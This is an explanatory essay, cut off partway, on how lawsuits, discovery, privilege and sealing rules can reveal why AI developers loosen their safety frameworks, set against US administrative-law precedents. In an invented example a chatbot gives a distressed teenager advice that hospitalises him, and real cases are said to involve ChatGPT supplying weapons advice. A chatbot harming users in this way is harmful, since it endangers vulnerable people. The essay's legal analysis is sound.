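# Lawsuits, Discovery and Minutes as the Record of AI Companies' Safety Decisions

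## What a reviewable record is, and why private AI companies need not keep one

Developers of advanced AI systems write their own safety policies, which set out how they test a model, when they release it and what they let it do. They sometimes revise these policies to permit what they previously forbade. A US federal agency that wants to weaken a safety rule must give its reasons and provide a judge with the file behind them. A private AI company that loosens its safety policy usually doesn't have to give anyone such a file. Outsiders learn its reasons from what it chooses to publish and from the internal emails, memos and board minutes that lawsuits and government demands uncover.

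In 1981 the federal car-safety regulator withdrew a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. Insurers sued, and the courts read the agency's explanation, found a serious gap in it and sent the decision back. In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, replaced its main safety policy with a version that moved away from firm commitments. It published a post with "some of the thinking behind the changes" (Anthropic, 2026). California already required large developers to publish a justification for such changes, but nobody outside the company had a standing right to read the rest of its reasoning.

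### The administrative record

The agency's file, which lawyers call the administrative record, contains the evidence and reasons before the agency when it made its decision. A court reviews the decision on that record. Section 706 of the U.S. Code's *Federal Administrative Procedure Act* requires a court to review "the whole record", or the parts the two sides cite, and to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". The section does not define the record or describe an adequate reason, and the Supreme Court worked that out case by case.

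Courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time. This rule comes from the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought some of its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, was considering their plans to reorganise it. The SEC approved a plan that denied those shares the gains other preferred shares would get. It based this on what it considered settled court-made principles about people in positions of trust, but the Court found that those principles did not ban the managers' purchases. The SEC's lawyers argued that its long experience with reorganisations justified the order anyway. That may have been a good argument, but the SEC had not relied on it when it made the decision, so the Court sent the case back.

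Justice Black, dissenting, thought this was a demand for "more words", and he had a point, because a duty to give reasons does not determine the outcome. In 1947 the Supreme Court recounted that the SEC, on its second look, had "recast its rationale, and reached the same result". This time the Court upheld the order.

*Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) settled which documents courts should use to review a federal agency's decision. The Secretary of Transportation had approved federal money for an interstate highway through a park in Memphis, although Congress allowed such routes only where no "feasible and prudent" alternative existed. He gave no reasons. When a citizens' group sued, the government produced affidavits written for the lawsuit, and the lower courts relied on them. The Supreme Court dismissed these as "post hoc" rationalisations, meaning reasons offered after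 a decision is challenged that were not given when it was made. It required courts to base their review on "the full administrative record that was before the Secretary" when he decided.

The Court also said that if officials left no written reasons, a judge may require those who took part in the decision to explain it in testimony. If they recorded findings at the time, a challenger must make a strong showing of bad faith before they can be questioned. Officials who write down their reasons when they decide therefore get considerable protection from later questioning, but company executives don't gain that protection in ordinary civil litigation by doing the same.

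The closest parallel to a loosened safety policy is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), about the withdrawn car-safety rule. That rule let manufacturers choose between airbags and automatic belts. When the industry planned to fit belts that people could easily detach, the regulator concluded that the rule might do little good and rescinded it. Manufacturers argued that courts should review this as lightly as they review a refusal to make a rule. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that an agency must supply "a reasoned analysis for the change" when it rescinds a rule. If the belts were ineffective, the agency could have stopped accepting them and required airbags alone, but "not one sentence" of its statement considered that option. On appeal, lawyers offered reasons against airbags, such as the difficulty of fitting them in small cars and the risk of a hostile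 public. The Court refused to consider these reasons because the agency had never given them.

The Court accepted that an agency may still withdraw a safety rule because it doubts the rule will work, provided it sets out its evidence and connects that evidence to its choice. In this case, reconsideration changed the result. According to a later Department of Justice brief, the Secretary of Transportation went on to require passive restraints in all new cars, after a phase-in that began in September 1986.

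### When the record hides the real reason

All of this assumes that the file is honest. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court reviewed one that was not. In March 2018 the Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship. The only reason he gave in his memo was that the Justice Department had requested better data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. He compared four options and weighed the risk that fewer households would respond. The memo looked careful, and the Court later held that the evidence before Ross supported his choice.

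States, cities and advocacy groups sued, and the government filed an administrative record that matched the memo. Soon afterwards it added a second memo, in which Ross disclosed that he had been considering the question since early 2017 and had asked whether the Justice Department would request it. The plaintiffs argued that the record must be incomplete. The trial judge agreed, and the parties added more than 12,000 pages. These showed that Ross had begun pursuing the question about a week into his tenure, and that his policy director did not know why Ross wanted it but saw his own job as finding "the best rationale". Staff had tried to get a request from two other offices before Ross himself approached the Attorney General.

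The judge also ordered discovery, the stage of a civil lawsuit in which each side can compel documents and sworn testimony. Courts reviewing an agency do not normally allow it. The order covered officials in both departments, but the Supreme Court put the questioning of Ross on hold, and he was never questioned. The justices then concluded, by five votes to four, that the stated reason "seems to have been contrived" and sent the decision back. With the census forms due at the printer, the government dropped the question within weeks, and the Congressional Research Service (2019) judged that the remaining challenges were probably moot.

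Discovery helped to prove the pretext here, but making the agency hand over a file that it already had to produce helped more. The trial judge thought the 12,000 pages it handed over were enough on their own, and the Supreme Court held that the outside discovery had come too early, although the fuller record later justified it. Someone who sues a private company has no such file to complete and must start with discovery.

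Justice Thomas, in dissent, objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted that an otherwise adequate reason was sincere. He feared "an endless morass of discovery". The majority agreed that courts should rarely review so extensive a record. Proposals to apply the same scrutiny to companies need to account for that burden of discovery.

### Five tests

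These cases yield five tests for a reviewable record: the people responsible for the decision made the record at the time, it is complete, it gives reasons, it names who decided, and a reviewer can get it soon enough to matter. No court has set out the tests in this form, and the cases support some of them better than others.

The Memphis affidavits failed because officials produced them for the dispute. If a newspaper reported that an AI company's staff had skipped a safety test, and a month later they wrote a memo explaining why the test had been unnecessary, the memo would fail for the same reason.

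Commerce's first filing was incomplete because it contained the Justice Department's letter and the Census Bureau's analyses but not the emails showing who had wanted the letter. A company's file would be incomplete in the same way if it kept the final risk assessment and left out an earlier draft with a worse rating.

The airbag case shows most clearly why a record needs to include reasons. A change log entry can be prompt and accurate in giving the old threshold, the new threshold and the date, but still not show a reviewer why anyone thought the new threshold was safe.

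The cases give the least guidance on naming who made a decision, because Congress had already put the Secretary of Commerce in charge of the census and the Secretary of Transportation in charge of highway money. Even so, Justice Blackmun remarked in *Overton Park* that successive officials in two departments had handled the approvals, which he thought helped explain the sketchy record. No statute specifies who inside a company may waive a safety test. If the minutes read only "leadership approved the release", nobody can find out whether the person who approved it had seen the test results.

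Court review can also come too late. By the time the Memphis case reached the Supreme Court, the state had bought its 26-acre strip of the park, and the justices told the trial court to use the quickest way of getting an explanation. In the census case, the Court skipped the appeals court to meet the printing deadline. AI policies change faster than highways get built. Anthropic lists three new versions of its policy that took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. Even a flawless file that a court opens two years after a release would probably concern a model and a policy that the company had long since replaced.

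### Safety frameworks and the ways to loosen them

A developer's safety policy includes all its written rules on testing, releasing or restricting its models, including published rules for how a model should behave. At the largest companies, the main part is a frontier safety framework, which covers the most capable models of the day. It names dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each, and commits the company to certain steps, up to withholding the model, if a model crosses a threshold. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both from 2023, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework from 2024. Their thresholds mainly concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), a critical overview from The AI Downside, points out that each company sets its own thresholds, grades its own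 compliance and can revise the document at will.

Loosening is a change or exception that lets a company do what its policy previously forbade, or skip what it previously required. One way to loosen a policy is to move a threshold. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, after its Astra model neared a critical threshold for cyber capability. A rewrite at that point could tighten or loosen the rules, but it is delicate either way because the people setting the new threshold already know roughly where their model stands.

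A company can also drop a commitment, as Anthropic did in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), wrote that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" in favour of its own judgement that a release does more good than harm. He still preferred an open revision to a silent one just before a launch. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, conceded the move away from hard commitments in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He added that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors did not accept similar limits. The two accounts differ more in tone than on the facts, and both describe a policy that Anthropic had the power to change.

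A company can also loosen its safety practices without changing its published policy. Executives might make a one-off exception and release a model before a required evaluation is finished, or they might shorten a test from four weeks to four days. Comparing versions of the policy would reveal neither change, so an outsider would depend more on internal records to detect them. A third-party review concluded in 2026 that leading AI companies had "quietly backed away from some safety protocols", according to Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

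### A document, a reason and a right to read it

Whether a document exists, whether it states the reason for a decision, and whether a reviewer has a right to read it are separate questions that arguments about corporate records tend to confuse. In the census case, the public memo gave a reason that was not the real one. The revealing emails existed for months before any plaintiff saw them.

Anthropic publishes a good deal, so it is a useful test of how far a voluntary record can go. Its policy page links new versions to a redline, a copy marked to show the changes. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives former safety goals. It shows, for example, that on 6 October 2026 the company met a goal on automated attacks against its own safeguards, and that on 19 October it took the goal off the roadmap. These documents show what changed and when. The company gives its reasons in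 the February post and in its periodic reports on risk. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, welcomed the reports and the roadmap but noted that they still largely rely on self-reporting. It also argued that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not keep. That seems right, although readers must then trust the company's account of its constraints.

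The voluntary record gives outsiders no right to read the underlying file. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) provides for external review, with sections on how to select the reviewers, what access they get and what the company may redact. Some outsiders therefore see more than the public does, but Anthropic wrote the terms and can change them, whereas a judge can review an agency without its permission.

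### Why company law and contract do not require such a record

The Administrative Procedure Act covers federal agencies, and an AI company is not one. Courts also apply the *Chenery* rule to agencies rather than to every public body. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* (Stack, 2007) observes that the Supreme Court regularly upholds legislation on grounds Congress never stated, and that appeals courts may affirm a lower court that gave the wrong reasons. The Supreme Court explained the rule for agencies in 1943 by saying that Congress had entrusted certain judgements to the agency, so a court that supplied better reasons would be doing the agency's job. A company that sets thresholds for its own model is not exercising power delegated by Congress, however many people its decision affects.

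Company law starts from the relationship between directors, the corporation and its shareholders. In Delaware, whose law governs many large US companies, courts apply the business judgment rule, which presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed the decision served the company. Unless a shareholder overcomes that presumption, the court does not ask whether the board's reasons were good or whether it overlooked an obvious alternative. Courts also presume that agencies acted properly, but *Overton Park* held that this "presumption of regularity" does not shield agencies from a "thorough, probing, in-depth review". Boards do keep minutes, which help directors defend themselves against shareholders by showing that they paid attention. The minutes need not explain why a safety threshold changed, and a decision to shorten a test may never reach the board.

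A contract claim requires a broken promise that another party can enforce. A framework that the company may revise at will is a poor basis for one, because the public gave nothing in exchange for it and the company breaks no promise by revising it. A large customer could negotiate safety terms, audit rights and record-keeping requirements into a purchase agreement, and a court would enforce them. Without the audit and record-keeping terms, a lawsuit would be about whether the company did what it promised and what the failure cost, and it could be decided without anyone learning why the company changed its mind.

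An outsider who wants a company's internal safety documents therefore usually has to sue over something else, such as an injury or a broken promise, and persuade a judge that the documents are relevant to that claim. Internal OpenAI documents became public this way in *Musk v. OpenAI*, a suit over the company's departure from its non-profit origins.

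## How a lawsuit brings internal documents into public view

An internal document must pass through several stages of a lawsuit before the public can read it, and it can stall at any of them. The following invented example illustrates these stages.

Suppose an AI company's safety policy requires four weeks of testing before each release. In March, executives want to cut this to four days for a new chatbot. A safety researcher sends the head of product a two-page memo warning that four days is too short to learn how the chatbot behaves in long conversations with people in distress. He replies "Understood, we're going ahead", and the company releases the chatbot in April. In September, a teenager who has talked to it every night all summer follows its advice and ends up in hospital. His parents have his phone, so they know what the chatbot told him, but they don't know that the memo exists.

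### Getting past the first motions

A federal court hears a case only if the person suing has standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches to a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The Supreme Court let only the 1,853 people whose reports the bureau had sent to outside businesses seek damages for the false flags, because the flags on the other 6,332 had stayed in the bureau's files.

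Unlike the teenager, a citizen who thinks four days of testing is reckless has no injury. So if a company quietly weakens the biological-weapons test in its frontier safety framework and no attack follows, there may be nobody who can sue over it.

The family also needs a legal claim, probably negligence or a defective product, and a court that will hear it. Many consumer contracts require private arbitration, where hearings are closed and discovery is usually more limited. If the teenager's account came with such terms, the company may try to move the case to arbitration. A bystander whom a user injures has not agreed to those terms.

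Next, the complaint has to survive a motion to dismiss. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), consumers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territory, but pointed only to the companies' similar behaviour. The Supreme Court held that this did not make an agreement plausible. It also worried that the cost of discovery would push companies into settling weak cases. In *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), the Court confirmed that the plausibility requirement covers all federal civil suits, and refused to open discovery to a plaintiff "armed with nothing more than conclusions".

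This makes it hard to sue over a secret decision, because the facts a plaintiff needs are in files they cannot yet demand. The parents avoid this problem because they can describe the conversations and the injury without knowing anything about the test. A complaint about the shortened test itself would need a leak, a whistleblower or some hint in the company's own publications. The federal rules do not automatically pause discovery while a judge considers a motion to dismiss, but judges can pause it, and in securities-fraud suits a statute requires a pause, with narrow exceptions. A plaintiff therefore can't count on seeing documents until the judge has denied the motion.

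In February 2026, an 18-year-old ChatGPT user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Victims and their families sued OpenAI in California, alleging that it was negligent in not reporting the shooter's conversations to the police. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company responded in September with dozens of motions arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia. It pointed out that they involve the province's police, mental health care, firearms rules and schools, and that the witnesses and records are there. That is a fair point about evidence of the shooter's life, but the records of what OpenAI's staff discussed before and after they banned the account are more likely to be at OpenAI, which has its headquarters in California.

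OpenAI's defence in Florida goes further. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company told a federal court that it could not have known what the gunman at Florida State University was planning in 2025 and had no duty to warn anyone. If a judge accepts an argument like that at the outset, the plaintiffs will not get to request internal memos, however damning they might be.

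### Asking for a document nobody outside has seen

If the parents' complaint survives, Rule 26(b)(1) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets each side obtain material that is not privileged, is relevant to a claim or defence, and is proportionate to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, the court considers the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the material would help to resolve the case, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. Before 2000 the rule allowed discovery on the whole subject matter of a dispute, but the present wording ties it more closely to what the plaintiff has alleged.

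The memo is clearly relevant to a negligence claim because it shows that the company knew about the danger and went ahead. A second memo, about cutting the biological-weapons test for the same model in the same week, probably isn't relevant, and the parents get only what bears on their son's injury. A judge reviewing an agency's decision would expect both memos in the file if they concerned that decision.

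Courts can interpret relevance broadly. In the copyright suits that news organisations and authors have brought against OpenAI in New York, the plaintiffs asked for records of ChatGPT conversations, of which the company keeps tens of billions. *When Chats Become Evidence* (Data Privacy + Security Insider, 2026) reports that Judge Sidney Stein upheld orders to produce a sample of 20 million. According to the National Law Review, he considered even conversations that reproduced none of the plaintiffs' work relevant, because they might support OpenAI's fair use defence. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* reports that his privacy concerns were met by the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order limiting who could see the logs.

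The process was slow. The plaintiffs asked the court in July 2025 to compel production of the ChatGPT logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it on 7 November and declined in December to reconsider, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) shows how many times a well-funded company can contest the production of one set of documents. OpenAI objected to the order before Judge Stein, asked Wang to reconsider, and objected separately when she extended the order to a second group of plaintiffs. Stein ruled on 5 January 2026, about six months after the original request.

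The parents' lawyers would send the company a written request for documents, such as all those about testing the model on users in distress. The company has 30 days to respond, although in practice the two sides then negotiate over whose files to search and which words to search for. The company's own lawyers run the search. If the researcher called her subject "long-context evals" and never wrote the word "distress", a search with badly chosen terms could miss the memo. The company may also have deleted the memo before it had any reason to expect a lawsuit.

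Lawyers can also question people under oath in depositions, normally up to ten for each side and seven hours for each witness. They can require the company to send someone to speak for it on topics they name. Depositions are often the best way to find out who approved a decision. They are less useful for finding out why, since a witness such as the head of product will be explaining, with a lawyer beside him, something he did perhaps two years earlier. Judges also tend to protect the most senior executives from questioning unless those executives know something that nobody else does.

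### Privilege, and safety reviews run through lawyers

The company may find the memo and refuse to hand it over. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The work-product rule protects material that someone prepares because they expect litigation, though an opponent with a strong enough need can sometimes get the factual parts. Neither protects the researcher's memo, because she wrote it to a product executive about a product decision. Adding the company's lawyer to the email would not have changed that.

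Suppose instead that the general counsel had asked her to write it so that the legal team could advise on liability. The company would then have a serious argument that it was privileged, based on *Upjohn v. United States* (1981). Upjohn, a drug company, had discovered that a subsidiary might have bribed foreign officials, and its general counsel sent questionnaires to managers around the world. The Supreme Court held that the answers were privileged, even though they came from employees well below the top. It added that privilege covers the communication but not the facts in it. The parents could therefore still ask the researcher under oath how many days the test had lasted, but not what she had told the lawyers about it.

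A safety review usually has more than one purpose, and courts disagree about when such a review is privileged. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington held that a military contractor's internal investigation was privileged because legal advice was "one of the significant purposes" behind it, even though regulations required the contractor to have a compliance programme. The appeals court that covers California requires legal advice to be the primary purpose, which is harder for a company to show. A federal judge hearing an injury suit under state law applies that state's privilege rules.

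Commissioning a report through lawyers does not always keep it confidential. After a data breach in 2019, the bank Capital One had its outside law firm commission a report from the security company Mandiant. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant for much the same work, and it gave the finished report to about fifty employees, four regulators and its accountant. A federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give the report to the customers who were suing, because the bank would have wanted a similar one even without a lawsuit. A safety evaluation that a published policy requires before every release looks vulnerable to disclosure for the same reason. A lawyers' review of whether the company may skip the evaluation looks much more likely to stay confidential, though it would be of more interest to anyone trying to reconstruct why a rule was loosened.

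A company can lose the protection of privilege. In November 2025 Wang ruled that OpenAI had waived privilege over its in-house lawyers' communications about deleting data from a pirate library, and ordered the company to hand them over. Bloomberg Law's *In Rare Move, OpenAI Must Share Lawyer Records* (2025) called this extraordinarily rare, and OpenAI said it would appeal. Even when privilege applies, the company normally has to list the documents it is withholding and describe them in enough detail for the other side to contest the claim. The parents might therefore learn only that the researcher wrote to the general counsel on 12 March about pre-release testing.

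### Conversations with AI assistants

Some deliberation that once happened by email now happens in chats with an AI model. The head of product might have asked a model to draft his reasons for shortening the test. In February 2026, courts began to rule on whether such conversations are protected, and they disagree.

In *United States v. Heppner*, a federal judge in New York ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection covered 31 documents recording a fraud defendant's conversations with Claude (Rakoff, 2026). Bradley Heppner had used Claude to work out his defence after learning that he was a target, and he later shared the results with his lawyers. Attorney-client privilege did not apply because Claude is not a lawyer, Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to pass data to third parties, and Heppner had not consulted Claude for legal advice at his lawyers'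 direction. Work-product protection did not apply because he had acted on his own. Rakoff added that if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, it "might arguably" have counted as their agent.

On the day Rakoff announced that result from the bench, a Michigan court reached the opposite result on work product in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes* attributes the difference to the Michigan judge's view that AI programs "are tools, not persons", so using one discloses nothing to anyone. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, Colorado magistrate judge Dominguez Braswell (2026) agreed in the case of a man suing his former employer without a lawyer. She reasoned that the civil rules protect a party's own preparation and that nearly all electronic communication passes through a third party. She still required him to name the AI tool he had used with confidential material.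 According to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs in on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026), a Texas judge also protected a non-lawyer's ChatGPT conversations in June and rejected Rakoff's reasoning, but ordered the plaintiff to disclose the case documents it had entered into ChatGPT.

All four rulings concern people preparing for litigation. The head of product was planning a launch in March and expected no lawsuit, so even the more protective judges would have little reason to shield his chat. Boies Schiller Flexner's *Are AI Chatbot Prompts Discoverable* takes the same view of employees in general, saying that they create material an opponent can obtain unless a lawyer is directing the work. Rakoff's point about confidentiality would apply less strongly to staff at an AI company who use its own model on its own servers, since they give nothing to an outsider, but his point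 that the software is not a lawyer would still fully apply.

Companies can respond by involving lawyers earlier. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) advises businesses to set up legal chatbots as agents of counsel and have lawyers oversee the use of AI in legal matters. A developer that defined "legal matters" broadly enough to include exceptions to its safety policy could at least argue for withholding much of the discussion about them.

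### Protective orders and sealing

If the judge rejects every objection and the company hands over the memo, the parents' lawyers can read it, but the public still can't. The two sides will almost certainly have agreed on a protective order, which limits who may see or use what they exchange. Under the order in *Morgan*, which is typical, either side could mark trade secrets, personnel information and other proprietary business information as confidential. The other side could not then disclose it without consent or the court's permission, apart from a few listed exceptions. Dominguez Braswell amended the order to stop the parties from uploading such material to ordinary versions of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The Supreme Court held in *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984) that such orders do not violate free speech, partly because pretrial discovery was never open to the public.

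Once a lawyer files the memo with the court, for example to oppose a motion that would end the case before trial, the public has a presumptive right to read it. A company that wants to keep it secret has to ask the judge to seal it. In the federal courts of California and neighbouring states, the company must give "compelling reasons" backed by specific facts if the filing bears on the merits of the case. A lower standard, good cause, applies to filings about side issues such as discovery disputes. Trade secrets can be a compelling reason, but embarrassment or the risk of further lawsuits is not enough.

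A protective order does not guarantee that exhibits will stay sealed. In the securities case *In re Upstart Holdings*, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio refused to keep exhibits sealed for an investment firm that was not a party, although the plaintiff had filed them under seal because of a protective order. Judges often review exhibits one at a time. When authors sued Meta over the books it used to train its models, a magistrate judge in San Francisco sealed a brief about privilege and fifteen exhibits in full (Hixson, 2024, *Order re Motion to Seal*). He called the complete sealing of four others "unjustified" and gave Meta a week to propose narrower redactions or publish them. In a second order the next day, he sealed four more exhibits, refused to seal two, and let Meta ask again to seal parts of one of those two.

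Sealed court records usually stay sealed unless someone objects, and the parties may not bother. In a Georgia defamation case against OpenAI, the judge sealed parts of the record in November 2024. They stayed sealed until a law clinic at New York University, which had no stake in the case, asked the court to release them. *Order Unsealing Records* (2025) notes that neither side opposed the request, which the judge granted after a hearing in April.

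The same test applied to more sensitive material in the Tumbler Ridge litigation, where OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted the shooter's ChatGPT conversations kept entirely out of public view. On 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, of the federal court in Northern California, ruled that they had not shown specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the public's interest in access. As CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports, OpenAI cited the Canadian police investigation, but the police had not asked for secrecy. It also cited British Columbia's privacy law, but only vaguely, and the province itself opposed sealing. Nobody from British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest in the month or more that the motions had been pending. OpenAI also relied on a US statute that restricts the disclosure of electronic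 communications, but did not show that it covered ChatGPT.

Corley called a "blanket" request "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already reported many of the conversations. She ordered their release on 8 December, except for advice on making explosives and other weapons. The two sides have 14 days to discuss a narrow proposal for sealing those passages. The plaintiffs had asked for that redaction and another covering possible sexual content involving a minor. Corley refused the second because the chatbot's responses to a self-described minor with mental health problems are central to the case.

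The logs are conversations between a user and a chatbot, so they don't contain OpenAI's deliberations about when to ban an account or call the police. A company could more plausibly defend the secrecy of an internal safety memo, which might describe a weakness that attackers could still exploit or a testing method that competitors would like to copy. The press would also rarely have reported the memo's contents already. Corley's reasoning suggests that the company would still have to identify the harmful passages and explain the harm, and a statement such as "we cut the test to four days" reveals neither a trade secret nor dangerous instructions.

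If the parents' case goes to trial, their lawyer can read the memo to the jury and reporters can print it. Only around one in a hundred federal civil cases reaches trial. Most of the rest end in dismissal or settlement. Settlements are usually confidential, and protective orders commonly require lawyers to return or destroy the other side's documents afterwards. If nobody has filed the memo in court by then, the public will probably never learn of it.

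### Could discovery replace an administrative record?

Some legal scholars see discovery as a form of regulation. Diego Zambrano of Stanford argued in *Discovery as Regulation* (2020) that where Congress relies on private lawsuits to enforce a statute, discovery serves the same purpose as an agency's subpoenas. It forces companies to disclose large amounts of information, and the prospect of disclosure changes how whole industries behave. Wendy Wagner of the University of Texas argued in *When All Else Fails* (2007) that manufacturers of dangerous products know far more than regulators about the risks and have reasons to withhold what they know. Injured people's lawyers have a financial motive to find that information and the legal power to demand it. The tobacco industry's internal archives are the best-known result.

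Both arguments are persuasive about discovery's value, but they don't transfer to safety policies without a loss. Zambrano's depends on statutes that private people can enforce. California's frontier AI law leaves it to the state attorney general to sue a developer that breaks its own framework. Wagner's depends on injured customers, and she presented tort suits as a support for regulators who lack information. Neither scholar set out to supply a reviewable record of one particular decision. For discovery to do that, five things have to be true:

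1. The decision left documents.
2. Someone can sue.
3. The documents are relevant to that person's claim.
4. They survive privilege and secrecy.
5. They emerge in time to matter.

The claim about documents is the easiest to believe, because testing a model produces results, schedules and messages whether or not anyone means to keep a record. Staff can be more honest in these than in a memo written for publication. In the census case, the emails exposed what the official memo had hidden. But nobody has to write down why they shortened a test, and discovery cannot produce a document that never existed. Staff who expect lawsuits may also settle sensitive questions by phone.

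Whether anyone can sue depends on the kind of risk. Chatbots have already led to many lawsuits, and in the Tumbler Ridge litigation a provincial government is suing alongside survivors. For the catastrophic risks that frontier frameworks address, people may be able to sue only after the disaster the frameworks were supposed to prevent. This seems the most serious weakness in the argument. An agency's critics also need standing, but a court can often review a weakened rule before it hurts anyone.

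The relevance requirement works well for obtaining safety documents in an ordinary negligence case. The plaintiff has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, so what it knew, what precautions it considered and why it rejected them are all relevant. The Supreme Court asked similar questions about airbags. But the claim determines which documents come out. A copyright suit can produce 20 million user conversations without producing any documents about the testing of weapons risks. If OpenAI wins its argument that it had no duty to warn, its reasons for not warning anyone will no longer be relevant either.

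Corley and Hixson both refused to let a company seal material wholesale, which is good reason for optimism about public access. But their rulings only help with documents that a party has filed, and companies have considerable control over which documents are filed. They can route a sensitive decision through their lawyers from the start, and later pay to settle the lawsuit.

The shooter's conversations are due for release within ten months of the attack, which is quick for litigation. But late disclosure does not help anyone correct the original decision, which the company may have replaced by the time the parents read the memo. It may improve the next decision, as Zambrano would argue, because executives who expect to see their emails in court will behave better now.

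The argument holds only if all of these conditions are met at once. If each were met in seven cases out of ten, independently of the others, all would be met in about one case in six. In reality they are not independent, because a grave and widely reported injury makes a lawsuit more likely and blanket secrecy harder to defend. Discovery therefore works best after the worst outcomes and reveals the least about decisions that were reckless but happened to turn out well.

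### Narrower disclosure in Europe

Most European countries have never had discovery on the American scale. In a typical civil-law system, a judge may order a party to produce a particular document, but the other side's lawyers can't demand every document on a topic and then question employees for days. To obtain a memo under these rules, the parents would have to describe it in their request, even though they had never heard of it.

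The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive partly changes this. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. Under Article 9, if a person seeking compensation presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must be able to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. Judges must consider trade secrets and other confidential information, and can restrict who sees them. The right belongs to people claiming for harm such as injury, damage to property or loss of personal data, so a researcher or campaign group can't use it to find out why a developer changed its policy.

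Unlike American negligence law, the directive also makes a manufacturer liable if its product was less safe than people are entitled to expect, even if the manufacturer took every care. The results of the four-day test would therefore matter more to a European court than the reasons for shortening it. If the company refused to disclose relevant evidence, Article 10 would require the court to presume that the product was defective unless the company proved otherwise. A developer might choose to lose one case rather than open its files. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI liability directive with its own disclosure rules for high-risk systems, but withdrew it in 2025.

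European claimants can also seek documents held in the United States under section 1782 of title 28 of the U.S. Code, which lets an American judge order a person or company in the judge's district to provide evidence for a foreign case. The Supreme Court held in *Intel v. Advanced Micro Devices* (2004) that the judge may do so even if the foreign court could not have ordered the same disclosure. The judge can refuse or narrow the request, and American privilege still applies. A family in Lyon could in principle ask a court in San Francisco for the memo, and so could the Tumbler Ridge families if OpenAI succeeds in sending their cases to British Columbia.

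## What Musk v. OpenAI revealed about safety decisions

*Musk v. OpenAI* got past almost every point at which a lawsuit can stall. The judge let the main claims go to a jury, and the two sides exchanged years of emails, texts and sworn testimony before a public trial in spring 2026. The case therefore had a better chance than most of producing a good record of an AI company's safety decisions.

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, gave it $38 million over several years and left its board in 2018. OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and Microsoft invested $13 billion between then and 2023. Musk first sued in San Francisco Superior Court. As Beaty and O'Brien (2024) reported on 1 March 2024, he accused OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of betraying the company's founding aim of benefiting humanity in pursuit of profit. He withdrew that suit in June and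 filed a larger one in federal court in August against Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the company. In November he added Microsoft as a defendant.

Two claims against OpenAI and its leaders reached the jury: breach of charitable trust (accepting money for a charitable purpose and then using it for something else) and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else). Musk also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach through its investments. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), Musk wanted up to $150 billion paid into OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, Altman and Brockman removed, and the for-profit company dismantled.

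In a motion to end the case before trial, OpenAI (2025) argued that no charitable trust existed, that Musk had no standing to enforce one, and that he had brought his fraud claims too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said at a January 2026 hearing that a jury would have to decide whether Altman had promised Musk that he would keep OpenAI a nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won’t Shake Musk’s Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026).

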